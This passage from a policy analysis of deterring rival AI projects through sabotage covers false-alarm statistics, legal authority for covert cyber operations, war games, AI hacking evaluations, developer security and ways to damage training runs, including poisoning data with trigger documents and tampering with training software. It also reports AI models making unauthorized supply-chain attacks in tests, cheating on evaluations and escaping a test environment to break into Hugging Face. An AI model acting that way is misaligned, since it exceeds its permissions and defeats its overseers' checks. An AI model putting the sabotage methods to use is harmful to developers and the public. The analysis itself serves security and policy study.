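Arnold argues that better indicators wouldn't be enough, because AI may advance faster than intelligence services can track it. In the extreme case, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a fast takeoff, AI would become superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. Frontier work is also scattered. Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories in the United States and several more in allied European countries, some with many sites. He thinks China can spy on American projects more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones, since American laboratories are badly secured and Chinese counterintelligence works under far fewer restrictions.

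Watching a rival can cause trouble, because an agent who can report on its progress can often steal its methods too. The worst outcome Arnold describes is a spiral in which each government knows the other has poor information. Each then expects a nervous rival to attack on thin evidence, and concludes it should attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but again they blame the AI race rather than MAIM. They think a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. They count on inspections, won through the pressure of deterrence, to let governments see more of each other's projects while a recursion is still under way. If governments still misunderstood each other's limits, they expect the target would learn from the early, milder attacks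 that it had crossed a line.

That last argument helps if the target misjudged where the line was, but not if the attacker was wrong about what the target was doing. China can't stop a recursion it hasn't started, and an unexplained attack on its cloud service might persuade it to start one. Blaming the race is the stronger reply, but it doesn't settle whether a declared policy of attacking suspicious projects would make officials quicker to act on bad evidence before any inspections had improved it.

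Hendrycks and Khoja also defend vague thresholds by pointing to the law, which constrains people with words like "reasonable" that nobody defines in advance. But a court decides what was reasonable after hearing both sides, whereas a state considering sabotage would interpret the threshold itself, using evidence that its rival might never see.

### A false alarm in numbers

Even a good indicator produces mostly false alarms if the thing it indicates is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that country B has 100 large AI projects, two of which are attempting a recursion, and that A's analysts rely on a sign that appears in 90% of dangerous projects and 10% of harmless ones. On average, the sign will flag 1.8 of the two dangerous projects and 9.8 of the 98 harmless ones. If A attacked every flagged project, about 84% of its targets would be harmless.

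If a second sign had the same error rates as the first, and its errors were unrelated to the first's, requiring both signs would greatly raise the chance that a flagged project was dangerous, to 62%. It would also raise the share of dangerous projects missed from 10% to 19%.

| Share of projects that are dangerous | Chance a flagged project is dangerous, one sign | Chance a flagged project is dangerous, two independent signs |
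|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 29% |
| 2% | 16% | 62% |
| 20% | 69% | 95% |

In practice, several indicators would often be wrong at once. In Arnold's cloud example, the chip stockpile, the new data centers and the extra power supply all have the same innocent cause, so analysts would learn little more from all three than from one. Following his advice to track many indicators would also produce more false alarms if any one of them were enough to trigger a warning. If ten independent signs each appeared in 10% of harmless projects, a harmless project would have a 65% chance of showing at least one.

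The table also shows that the credibility of an alarm depends heavily on the share of projects that are dangerous, which nobody knows. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, but planning to automate research someday doesn't mean they are attempting it now. An analyst who took that majority as the share of dangerous projects would believe almost any alarm.

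A government might attack even if the alarm was probably false. At a 16% chance of danger, attacking is the better choice if ignoring a real threat would do more than about 5.4 times as much harm as attacking a harmless project, including the harm of any war that followed. This assumes that the attack would work. A government that expected superintelligence to end its independence could easily put the ratio higher, and Arnold makes a related point when he says that the harm from missing a real threat becomes existential. Officials could follow this reasoning correctly, and most of the projects they attacked could still be harmless.

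### Who may give the order in the United States

American law has no special procedure for attacking a foreign AI project. The general rules for secret operations abroad would apply, and they depend on which agency acts.

The statute defines a covert action as one meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while the government's role stays hidden. Only the president can authorize one, and must conclude in a written document called a finding that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. The president must also report the finding to the congressional intelligence committees, normally before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the report can go to only eight leaders of Congress. Members can object and Congress can refuse to fund an operation, but Congress does not vote on whether to approve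 it.

Military operations follow different rules. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, grew out of an effort to combine intelligence authority under Title 50 of the United States Code with military authority under Title 10, its founding commander, Keith Alexander, said at a conference in March 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026). In 2018 Congress classified clandestine military cyber operations as a traditional military activity, which takes them outside the definition of covert action. The president or the secretary of defense can approve them without a finding. The secretary must notify the congressional defense committees of sensitive operations, but only within 48 hours afterward.

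The same sabotage could require the president's signature and advance notice to Congress if the CIA carried it out, but neither if Cyber Command did. A 2018 US law lets the military disrupt active, systematic and ongoing campaigns of cyberattacks by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. A training run isn't a cyberattack, so this permission would not seem to cover sabotaging one unless officials tied the run to hacking already under way.

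Presidents can impose stricter rules than the statutes do. A 2012 directive from President Obama required the president's approval for operations that could have significant consequences. President Trump replaced it in 2018 with a classified memorandum that let him delegate more decisions. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat*, a critical commentary, describes successive administrations as giving Cyber Command wider authority and faster approvals. It adds that cyber operations appeal to policymakers because they seem to punish an adversary without a hard fight over legislation or spending.

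Because the current directives are secret, outsiders can't tell whether sabotage of Chinese AI would formally need the president's approval. An operation that risked war with China would very probably go to the president whatever the rules required, but one that officials described as a small technical disruption, designed to look like a bug, might not.

### What is known of the Chinese chain of command

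The Chinese government publishes much less about such decisions. Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and, since a 2024 reorganization, has directly overseen the military's Cyberspace Force. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, runs its own hacking operations. Both get help from outside the government. Homeland Security Newswire describes a large network of contractors, universities and technology companies that supply infrastructure and tools, and Remler notes that a 2017 law requires every organization and citizen to cooperate with national intelligence work.

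China has no public counterpart to the American finding or to the duty to notify a legislature. Judging from how concentrated power is in China, Xi would probably have to approve an attack on an American data center. But China also uses contractors, so if a contractor's software damaged an American training run, officials in Washington would have to work out whether Xi had ordered the damage, a ministry had exceeded its instructions, or the contractor had made a mistake while spying.

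### Who advises, and what they stand to gain

Each of the four former officials on the conference panel had led both the National Security Agency, which collects foreign intelligence, and Cyber Command. Under that arrangement, one officer supervises many of the people who gather evidence about a rival's project and the people who would attack it. The officer may still prefer watching the project to attacking it, because an attack might expose the analysts' hidden access. Mike Rogers, who held both jobs from 2014 to 2018, recalled asking whether cyber operations could avoid compromising intelligence sources.

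AI companies have more direct interests. A government would almost certainly consult them because they understand frontier AI better than most officials, but they compete with the companies it would be asking about. Remler says that Chinese developers price their systems to undercut American ones, and a long unexplained delay at DeepSeek or Moonshot would win American companies some customers. AI companies also supply much of the evidence. Remler's hacking comparison uses scores that Anthropic and xAI published for their own models, and one of his main examples of Chinese misuse comes from an Anthropic report about a nearly automated hacking campaign run on Anthropic's own system.

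The evidence could still be true, and Anthropic was probably the only organization that could have seen that campaign. There is no public sign of an AI company urging a government to sabotage a competitor. American companies have a strong reason not to, since their own data centers would be obvious targets for retaliation. Chinese officials would face the same difficulty with their own advisers. Zhipu, for instance, earns much of its revenue from state-owned companies and has close ties to the government.

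Researchers depend on a fairly small set of funders. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization, paid for Remler's report. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* lists Coefficient Giving among the donors behind a series of crisis games. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings, and CNAS says it keeps sole control of its work. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers and directs the center that funds it, but it still published Arnold's criticism of his proposal. Funding is more likely to affect which dangers researchers study than what they conclude about them.

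### What players did in simulated crises

RAND's war games are the closest thing to evidence of how American officials might decide. RAND ran 26 of them between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios, one of which, Cyber Surprise, was about a Chinese breakthrough in AI for software and hacking. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes six sessions in 2025 with RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in emergencies.

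In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China has built LING MAO, a system that can analyze, write and repair software. As it comes into use, the weaknesses that American agencies had long used to enter China's networks disappear. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and disrupt Taiwan as a typhoon approaches. The evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible but does not prove it. The attacker might instead be an AI system that its operators no longer control, or a third party taking advantage of the confusion.

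Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system LING MAO or use what remained of American access before it vanished, and some suggested operations to acquire the model. Yet the players had no reliable information about what LING MAO could do or how far comparable American models had advanced. They repeatedly asked for advance plans for protecting critical infrastructure, handling economic disruption and working with allies.

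The first alarming sign in this story came from defensive work, when LING MAO repaired Chinese software and the United States could no longer break in. A country that used AI only to secure its own networks could cause the same loss of access, and an American agency might well see it as preparation for an attack.

Six sessions are too few to predict what a real cabinet would do, and the format encourages drastic choices. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that every exercise in the series presents an acute crisis for national or economic security, and players don't face actual retaliation. Because cyberattacks were already under way in Cyber Surprise, it is weak evidence of whether officials would attack a training run when there were no such attacks. It does suggest that officials don't wait just because they know little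 about a rival's system.

Uncertainty about who launched an attack can matter just as much. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a different exercise, run four times, in which rogue AI agents carried out a global cyberattack. Players favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. A president who sabotaged a Chinese project over an attack that China hadn't launched, or had lost control of, would punish a government whose help might be needed to stop the attack.

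RAND has since begun to study the decision more directly. Its *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about the conditions under which competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other's AI progress. In August 2026 CNAS urged American policymakers to run a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also urged them to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds.

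CNAS doubts how much such tracking could show. The arrival of AGI might be neither a single event nor observable, and a country that had AGI might be unable to turn it into wealth or military power. Knowing that China had crossed a performance threshold would therefore not establish how dangerous this was. CNAS also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops AGI first, which would not require destroying anything. Remler's six recommendations are more cautious still, covering testing, security warnings, work with allies and regular public reports, and none calls for an attack on a Chinese developer.

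### Judging a rival without a neutral body

The United States and China are rivals, so each would have a stake in its judgment of the other's AI project. The UN Security Council could in principle rule that a project threatened international peace, but either country could veto the ruling. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and reports what it finds, but no equivalent body has access to frontier AI projects.

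Governments have misjudged a similar question before. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq largely because their intelligence services believed it had chemical and biological weapons. UN inspectors, who were in Iraq until shortly before the invasion, had not found any and wanted more time. Later investigations found no stockpiles. The inspectors were closer to the truth, which is an argument for using neutral inspectors, but the invasion also shows that governments can overrule them.

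There is still a case for leaving the decision to governments. A state's best evidence may come from a spy or a hidden foothold in a rival's network, and it would lose that source by sharing the evidence with an international panel. A panel could also be slow or deadlocked. A government that decides wrongly faces retaliation, which gives it a reason for care that a neutral panel wouldn't have. This argument is much weaker for covert sabotage, since officials who expect never to be caught have less to fear from a mistake.

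A national decision can also include checks. A president could require a written finding for any sabotage of an AI project, whichever agency carried it out, and could assign analysts who don't answer to Cyber Command to argue that the project is harmless. These checks might take several days. A government would have time for them if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a recursion would need months to produce superintelligence. If the recursion took only hours, there would be no time to check the evidence, and probably none to carry out the sabotage.

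## How a temporary AI advantage could open a rival's networks, and how developers defend them

A government would need a way into a rival's systems to sabotage its AI project. Breaking into a guarded network takes skilled people a long time, but a country with a lead in AI might use its better models to do part of the work. The advantage would be temporary, because the rival's own models would soon be able to find the same weaknesses, and its engineers could then repair them.

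### From a better model to usable access

An intruder has to find a flaw in the target's software that the owner hasn't repaired, then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of a machine. That machine rarely runs the AI training itself, so the intruder must move through the network to the systems that do. A saboteur who wants to choose when to strike must also stay hidden, perhaps for months, because a defender who notices the intrusion can cut off access.

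AI has most clearly sped up finding flaws and writing exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company's staff had the model attack a widely used browser and an operating system, both with strong protections. Astra had the source code and up to 64 subordinate agents, but no expert hints. It found previously unknown flaws in both. After 29 hours it broke into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some normal protections, and it took 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the public version. It produced a working exploit for the operating system within 12 hours. That exploit works only for someone who can already run programs on the machine, so it would help an intruder extend their access but not gain it in the first place.

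Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers a wider range of targets. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, tested the model on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models did better on the challenges Irregular had rated hard than on those it had rated medium, so the ratings are only a rough guide to difficulty. Neither model solved any of the seven in the top category, and Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI described its two targets as hardened, but the two companies may define the word differently. An attacker also wouldn't normally have the source code of a rival's in-house software.

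Staying hidden has improved much less. On Irregular's tests of evading detection, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and its predecessor 51%.

### The British government's tests

AISI has tested models on two kinds of problem. In its narrow tasks, a model must find and use a weakness in a small, self-contained system. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

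AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

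In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer Mythos also finished Cooling Tower, a range that includes the kind of equipment that controls physical machinery, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had failed there because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, before reaching the part that tests skill with industrial controls. That skill would matter to a saboteur because data centers depend on such controls for power and cooling.

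The speed of improvement is harder to measure than the direction. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the longest tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. But AISI has only six narrow tasks that it expects to take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so these tasks can no longer measure the limits of the best models.

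In September, AISI reported that in simulations, Astra made unauthorized attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This behavior would be a risk for anyone planning to release the model into a rival's network. AISI began follow-up experiments to learn whether Astra did this only because it had recognized the targets as simulated.

### What the simulations leave out

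AISI's ranges have no human defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Every attempt starts inside the network, and the designers made sure an attack route existed. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

Even a small risk of discovery at each step adds up over a long attack. Suppose that each of the 32 steps had a 2% chance of raising an alarm that somebody acted on. A model that made no mistakes would still have only a 52% chance of finishing unnoticed. At 5% per step, the chance would fall to 19%. A saboteur who had to wait weeks for the right moment would run a further risk of discovery every day.

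In some ways, the tests understate what a government could do. Performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, and using that many cost only about $85 with Opus 4.6. An intelligence agency could spend thousands of times more and would have experts to help when the model got stuck. AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which makes the success rates harder to interpret.

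### How long the edge lasts

The best public estimate of the lag comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 narrow tasks with five attempts at each, and looked for earlier American models that had done about as well. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a model almost seven months older. These comparisons put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

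V4-Pro doesn't quite fit the four-to-seven-month figure. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the leading models for hacking even when it came out. AISI gives its cyber ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. It also warns that the four-to-seven-month figure can't be used to predict whether Chinese models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

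Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on July 16, was an early test of that question. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the model jointly with AISI.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Average steps on The Last Ones, of 32 | Completed attempts, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (US) | February | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (US) | April | 22 | 3 |
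| GLM-5.2 (China) | June | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (China) | July | 17 | 1 |

Kimi K3 was about five months behind on average, but it did much worse at writing exploits. Given 41 known flaws in a browser component, it never gained full control of the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. A lead in exploit writing may therefore last longer than a lead in moving through a network, and the ability to write exploits that a rival's engineers didn't expect would be useful to a government. Four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of the lead in hacking skill overall, but a weak one for exploit writing, the most valuable part of that skill.

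At AISI's February rate of improvement, a lag of that length means the leader's models can reliably do tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the follower's can. This advantage is real but not overwhelming. The estimate compares public releases, but a government with early access to its own companies' models would have a longer lead, and China's agencies may have models that nobody outside has tested.

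### Whether that is long enough to get in

There appears to be no public figure for how long a state needs to break into a frontier AI developer, but the well-documented SolarWinds operation, discovered in December 2020, gives some idea. Russian intelligence had entered the American software company by September 2019, and a tampered update reached its customers, including US government agencies, in March 2020. Getting from the first access to the real targets therefore took at least six months, about as long as the AI advantage lasts.

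How much AI would shorten such an operation depends on which parts it speeds up. Suppose breaking into country B's data center would take country A a year without AI, with three months spent finding flaws and writing exploits and nine on everything else. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the operation still takes 9.3 months, which is longer than A's AI advantage lasts. If AI also halves the other nine months, the total is 4.8 months. There is much less evidence for the second speedup, because those nine months include the slow, careful work of avoiding detection.

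A only has to break in while its edge lasts, and can finish the sabotage later. It could use a new model to get into B's networks before B's training run began and then wait, since a three-month run would end before an operation that started with it could succeed. Strategists call this pre-positioning, and China has done it without advanced AI. *Red Kraken*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group whose access to American communications, energy, transport and water systems analysts read as preparation for disruption in a crisis. American agencies said in 2024 that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years.

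A patient attacker can thus break into old, poorly guarded systems without a better model. Patience helps less against the largest AI data centers, which are too new for anyone to have had hidden access to them for five years. An attacker can also lose hidden access as the defender's tools improve. In the RAND game, a Chinese AI system repaired the flaws that American agencies had relied on. A would probably be most at risk of losing its access about half a year after the break-in, when B had a model as good as the one A used.

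### How well developers are defended

RAND's 2024 scale, the usual measure of AI developers' security, has five levels. Each describes the attackers that a developer at that level should be able to stop in most cases.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading states' hacking agencies |
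| 5 | The same agencies' highest-priority operations |

A government that believed a rival was about to build superintelligence would surely make the operation a top priority, so only level 5 security would be enough to stop it. RAND judged that no developer could reach that level yet, and that getting there would take years and probably require help from national security agencies.

The levels measure protection against theft of the weights, so a developer could reach a high level and still be vulnerable to sabotage. Limits on how much data can leave a building make a model harder to steal but don't stop an attacker from damaging it. Encryption keeps a thief from using a stolen checkpoint, but an attacker can destroy the checkpoint without decrypting it.

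Developers have improved their security but remain well short of level 5, as far as outsiders can judge. The security standard that Anthropic adopted for its most capable models in May 2025 covered attacks by criminal groups but not by state programs that specifically targeted the company, which puts it at roughly level 3. When OpenAI found in 2026 that Astra might reach its highest risk category for hacking, it paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter new rules, which required isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for weights. OpenAI also began encrypting Astra's checkpoints and monitoring everything the model did with software tools. Much of this guards against the model itself as well as intruders.

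Isolating a network from the internet removes the easiest ways in, but state saboteurs still reached the offline control systems of an Iranian nuclear plant. Isolation is inconvenient for AI developers, because a data center that answers customers' questions has to be connected, and much of the later training involves models using software tools, which are easier to provide on a connected system. Developers can also be wrong about whether a system is isolated. In July 2026 OpenAI models under evaluation reached the internet from an environment the company had thought was closed and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, though this was a case of models getting out rather than letting anyone in.

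Employees can get around an isolated network. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers while working with Chinese companies. The charges concerned theft, but such files could also help a saboteur. The risk depends heavily on how many people have access. If 2,000 employees could each reach the systems that run training, and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working for a rival, the chance of at least one such insider would be 86%. With 50 employees it would be about 5%. Cutting access that sharply would slow the developer's research, since many of the excluded employees would need those systems to do their jobs.

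Developers can also use their best models to find flaws before an enemy does. OpenAI built 22 challenges around software similar to what it uses internally, and in all but one of them the flaw was previously unknown. Astra exploited the flaw in ten of the challenges, and its predecessor did so in one. OpenAI says other layers of protection surround such software, and it is reporting the flaws so that they can be repaired. Owners have an advantage over intruders because they have their own source code and can test openly, while intruders have to guess and avoid detection. But owners must repair every serious flaw, because an intruder needs only a few that work.

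The leading country has better models both for attacking and for checking its own code. This weakens the central scenario of MAIM, in which a follower sabotages the leader. The follower's hackers would be using models half a year behind those defending the target, and would have to rely on insiders, suppliers or access they had gained earlier. An AI agent went through suppliers in a July 2026 CSIS exercise about a crisis over Taiwan, in which it played Beijing against members of Congress. When the players defended ports and other transport hubs, the agent attacked the software companies that served them. The result is only suggestive, because the rules rewarded attacks on whatever the players had left exposed, but AI developers also depend on suppliers they don't control.

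### Weak enough for states, strong enough against thieves

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In one, "Threat of Sabotage", AI develops slowly because countries threaten to interfere with each other's projects and perhaps sometimes do so. MIRI rates the risk of war in this scenario as high, the risk of losing control of AI as medium, and the risk of misuse by criminals and terrorists as low.

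The scenario requires developers to be secure enough to keep non-state groups from stealing their models, but insecure enough for rival governments to see their progress and sabotage it. On RAND's scale, every major developer would have to be at level 3 or 4. MIRI considers it an open research question whether AI projects will have this level of security.

AI narrows that band. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro, and their safeguards did little to block AISI's tests. A 100-million-token run costs an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Criminals can therefore cheaply get roughly the hacking skill that the best American models had half a year earlier. Developers who strengthened their defenses enough to stop these criminals would also stop some government hackers. The band probably wouldn't disappear, because governments can recruit insiders, tamper with supplies and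 wait for years, which few gangs can do. But nobody could set it deliberately, because a developer learns how good its security was only after a break-in.

Criminals can download published weights without having to steal them, so the low rating for misuse holds only if the most dangerous models stay private. If Chinese developers caught up, most of them would have to stop publishing their weights for that rating to still hold.

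### If only missiles were left

Stronger security could also push a frightened government toward a more violent attack. *Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race, especially if a country can't convincingly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. The paper also questions how long covert sabotage will stay possible, and losing that option would make a violent attack more likely. If developers closed off every quieter option, the government would have only missiles left. Delaney argues against the highest level of cybersecurity for the same reason.

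The argument assumes that a government that couldn't sabotage a project through cyberattacks would bomb it instead. Some governments would, if they thought their survival was at stake, but many would give up, because a missile strike on American or Chinese soil could start a war between nuclear powers. Suppose a strike would do 50 times as much harm as cyber sabotage, including the consequences of each. Closing the cyber option would then reduce expected harm only if fewer than one in 50 would-be saboteurs turned to missiles. If a strike were only ten times as harmful, the limit would be one in ten. Nobody knows the real proportion, but it would probably be highest when a rival seemed close to superintelligence, which is the case MAIM is about.

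A government facing a hardened data center could still recruit an employee, interfere with a supplier or block chip sales, so "only missiles" is also an exaggeration. Missiles might not fully replace cyberattacks, since Rehman and colleagues doubt that either country could hit all the necessary targets without nuclear weapons.

Both arguments assume that a whole project has one level of security. A developer could in principle guard its weights at level 5 but leave its power supply or cooling easier to disrupt, which would prevent theft while still letting a rival government halt the work. This would come closest to meeting MIRI's condition. But the company would have to leave a known weakness in a building worth billions of dollars and trust that only a government with good reason would use it.

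## Which parts of an AI project can be damaged by cyber means

An intruder inside a rival's systems still has to choose what to damage. Hendrycks and colleagues write of the "relative ease" of sabotaging a destabilizing AI project. They class preparing cyberattacks on data centers as a "tame" technical problem, meaning one with clear limits and a clear test of success, and surveilling rivals and setting thresholds as "wicked" problems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, published two months later, lists as open research questions what methods countries might use against each other's projects and how well those methods would work.

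The public evidence is closer to MIRI's view. The easiest damage to cause is usually easy to notice and repair, and damage that is very hard to notice may not slow a project much. The table covers six targets. Its timing estimates are rough judgments because nobody has published measurements.

| Target | What the developer would lose | Would it look like an ordinary fault? | When the developer would notice | Public evidence |
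|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Control over the model's behavior in rare situations | There might be no visible fault | Perhaps never | Experiments on small models |
| Training software | Computing time, and perhaps some of the model's quality | Yes, it would resemble a bug | Weeks or months, if the errors were small | Malware that falsified nuclear weapons simulations; no AI case |
| Weights and checkpoints | Work done since the last good copy | Deletion would not; alteration might | Within hours for deletion; at the next file check for alteration | No public case |
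| Chips and their supply | Computing power until replacements arrived | Yes, if the faults were rare and scattered | Hours for crashes, longer for silent errors | Records of natural faults only |
| Power and cooling | Computing time at a whole site, and perhaps equipment | Once, perhaps, but not repeatedly | Minutes | AISI's simulations; no AI case |
| People | Working time, and trust in tools and colleagues | Yes | The lost time soon, the cause perhaps never | Indirect, from the weapons malware |

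### How often training runs fail without any help

Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models gives an unusually detailed count of faults. Over 54 days of pre-training on about 16,000 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of these stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software handled all but three of the stops without significant help from engineers, and the chips did useful work more than 90% of the time. These figures are more than two years old and come from a much smaller cluster than today's largest. At the same rate of stops per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

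Faults on this scale make sabotage hard to detect. If a saboteur caused one extra stop a day in Meta's run, the engineers would see about 61 stops a week instead of the expected 54. But if faults strike at random, the weekly count would differ from 54 by seven or more about one week in three even without sabotage. The engineers would need about two months of records before the total looked clearly unusual.

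The same faults have forced developers to build ways to recover quickly from stops, which would also help a victim of sabotage. Meta's figures imply that the average stop delayed its run by less than 20 minutes, so one extra stop a day would slow the run by little more than 1%. To stretch a three-month run to four months, a saboteur would have to cause at least 17 stops a day on top of the usual eight, and engineers would not put that down to bad luck. A saboteur who relied on crashes would therefore struggle to do serious harm without being noticed.

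Silent errors are more dangerous, because a faulty chip can return wrong numbers without stopping the run. Google wrote in its 2023 report on the first Gemini models that it expected such errors to affect training every week or two. Meta blamed them for six of its stops, or one every nine days. Google looked for faulty machines by repeating computations and comparing the results, which works when one chip's answer differs from the others. This check would not detect tampered software that made every machine give the same wrong answer.

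### Training data

Help Net Security describes contaminating a rival's training data as a low-cost method of sabotage, based on a finding in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The paper, by a team that included researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, examined how much of a model's training data an attacker would have to control. Earlier research had assumed a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would mean an impractical amount of text.

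The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. Larger models were trained on more ordinary text, with the largest getting over 20 times as much as the smallest. Even so, 250 documents were enough and 100 were too few at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

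The number of planted examples again mattered far more than their share when the researchers taught an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. The same was true when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The largest model in the experiment was small by frontier standards. Meta's biggest Llama 3 model, already two years old, has about 30 times as many weights. The planted behaviors were also simple, and the researchers did not test whether these would survive full post-training. In one test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger. Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

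Planting a trigger is also very different from ruining a model. The attacker in this research wants the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent, since otherwise the developer might investigate. Models fine-tuned on planted examples did about as well on standard tests as models without them. A likely reason so few documents suffice is that the trigger phrase hardly occurs anywhere else, so ordinary text doesn't counteract the planted examples. Arithmetic and grammar occur in millions of documents, which false examples would have to outweigh. If, for illustration, an attacker had to corrupt 1% of the data to damage general ability, they would need about 89 million documents of the average length used in the experiment for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

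A government that planted a trigger would therefore get a hidden weakness in the rival's finished model, which could matter a great deal if the rival's army or banks relied on that model. It would delay the rival only if the developer found the trigger and decided to train the model again. Planting text online might also harm the attacker's own country because, as Qian observes, American and Chinese developers pre-train largely on the same internet. Post-training data would be a more selective target. Souly and colleagues point out that some of it comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but that researchers know less about how practical this would be.

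### Training software

Somebody, very probably a state, has already used malware to corrupt another country's scientific calculations. The malware, fast16, dates from about 2005. SentinelOne, a security company, published the first analysis in April 2026, and Symantec, another security company, then confirmed its purpose in *Fast16*. The malware falsified the results of commercial software that engineers use to simulate explosions, but only when they appeared to be simulating a nuclear weapon. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the engineers would have concluded that their design had failed when it might have worked.

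The physicist David Albright told Zero Day that the evidence suggests Iran was the target, though he could not rule out North Korea or Syria. Homeland Security Newswire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs* narrows the likely target to the team that calculated how the explosives would compress the uranium. The evidence that the United States, Israel or an ally wrote fast16 is circumstantial, and includes a mention of fast16 in a tool that hackers stole from the National Security Agency. Symantec found that the malware supported up to ten releases of the simulation software, which suggests that the attackers kept up with their targets' updates for years.

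Nobody outside the target country knows how well the sabotage worked. Albright thinks that results 1% to 5% too low would not have struck the engineers as odd, and that they would have wasted time and lost morale trying to fix a sound design. Symantec thinks an expert might have noticed inconsistencies between the altered values and the rest of the simulation. It also found that the attackers had apparently added support for an older release of the software after a newer one. The engineers may have gone back to the older release because they blamed the software for the results, which would mean they had noticed a problem but misread its cause.

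According to SentinelOne's report, as quoted in Security Affairs' *Fast16*, checking the calculations on a separate system would have foiled the sabotage. But the malware spread to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on one of them would have got the same wrong answer. An AI developer has the same problem on a larger scale, because tens of thousands of machines run identical training software.

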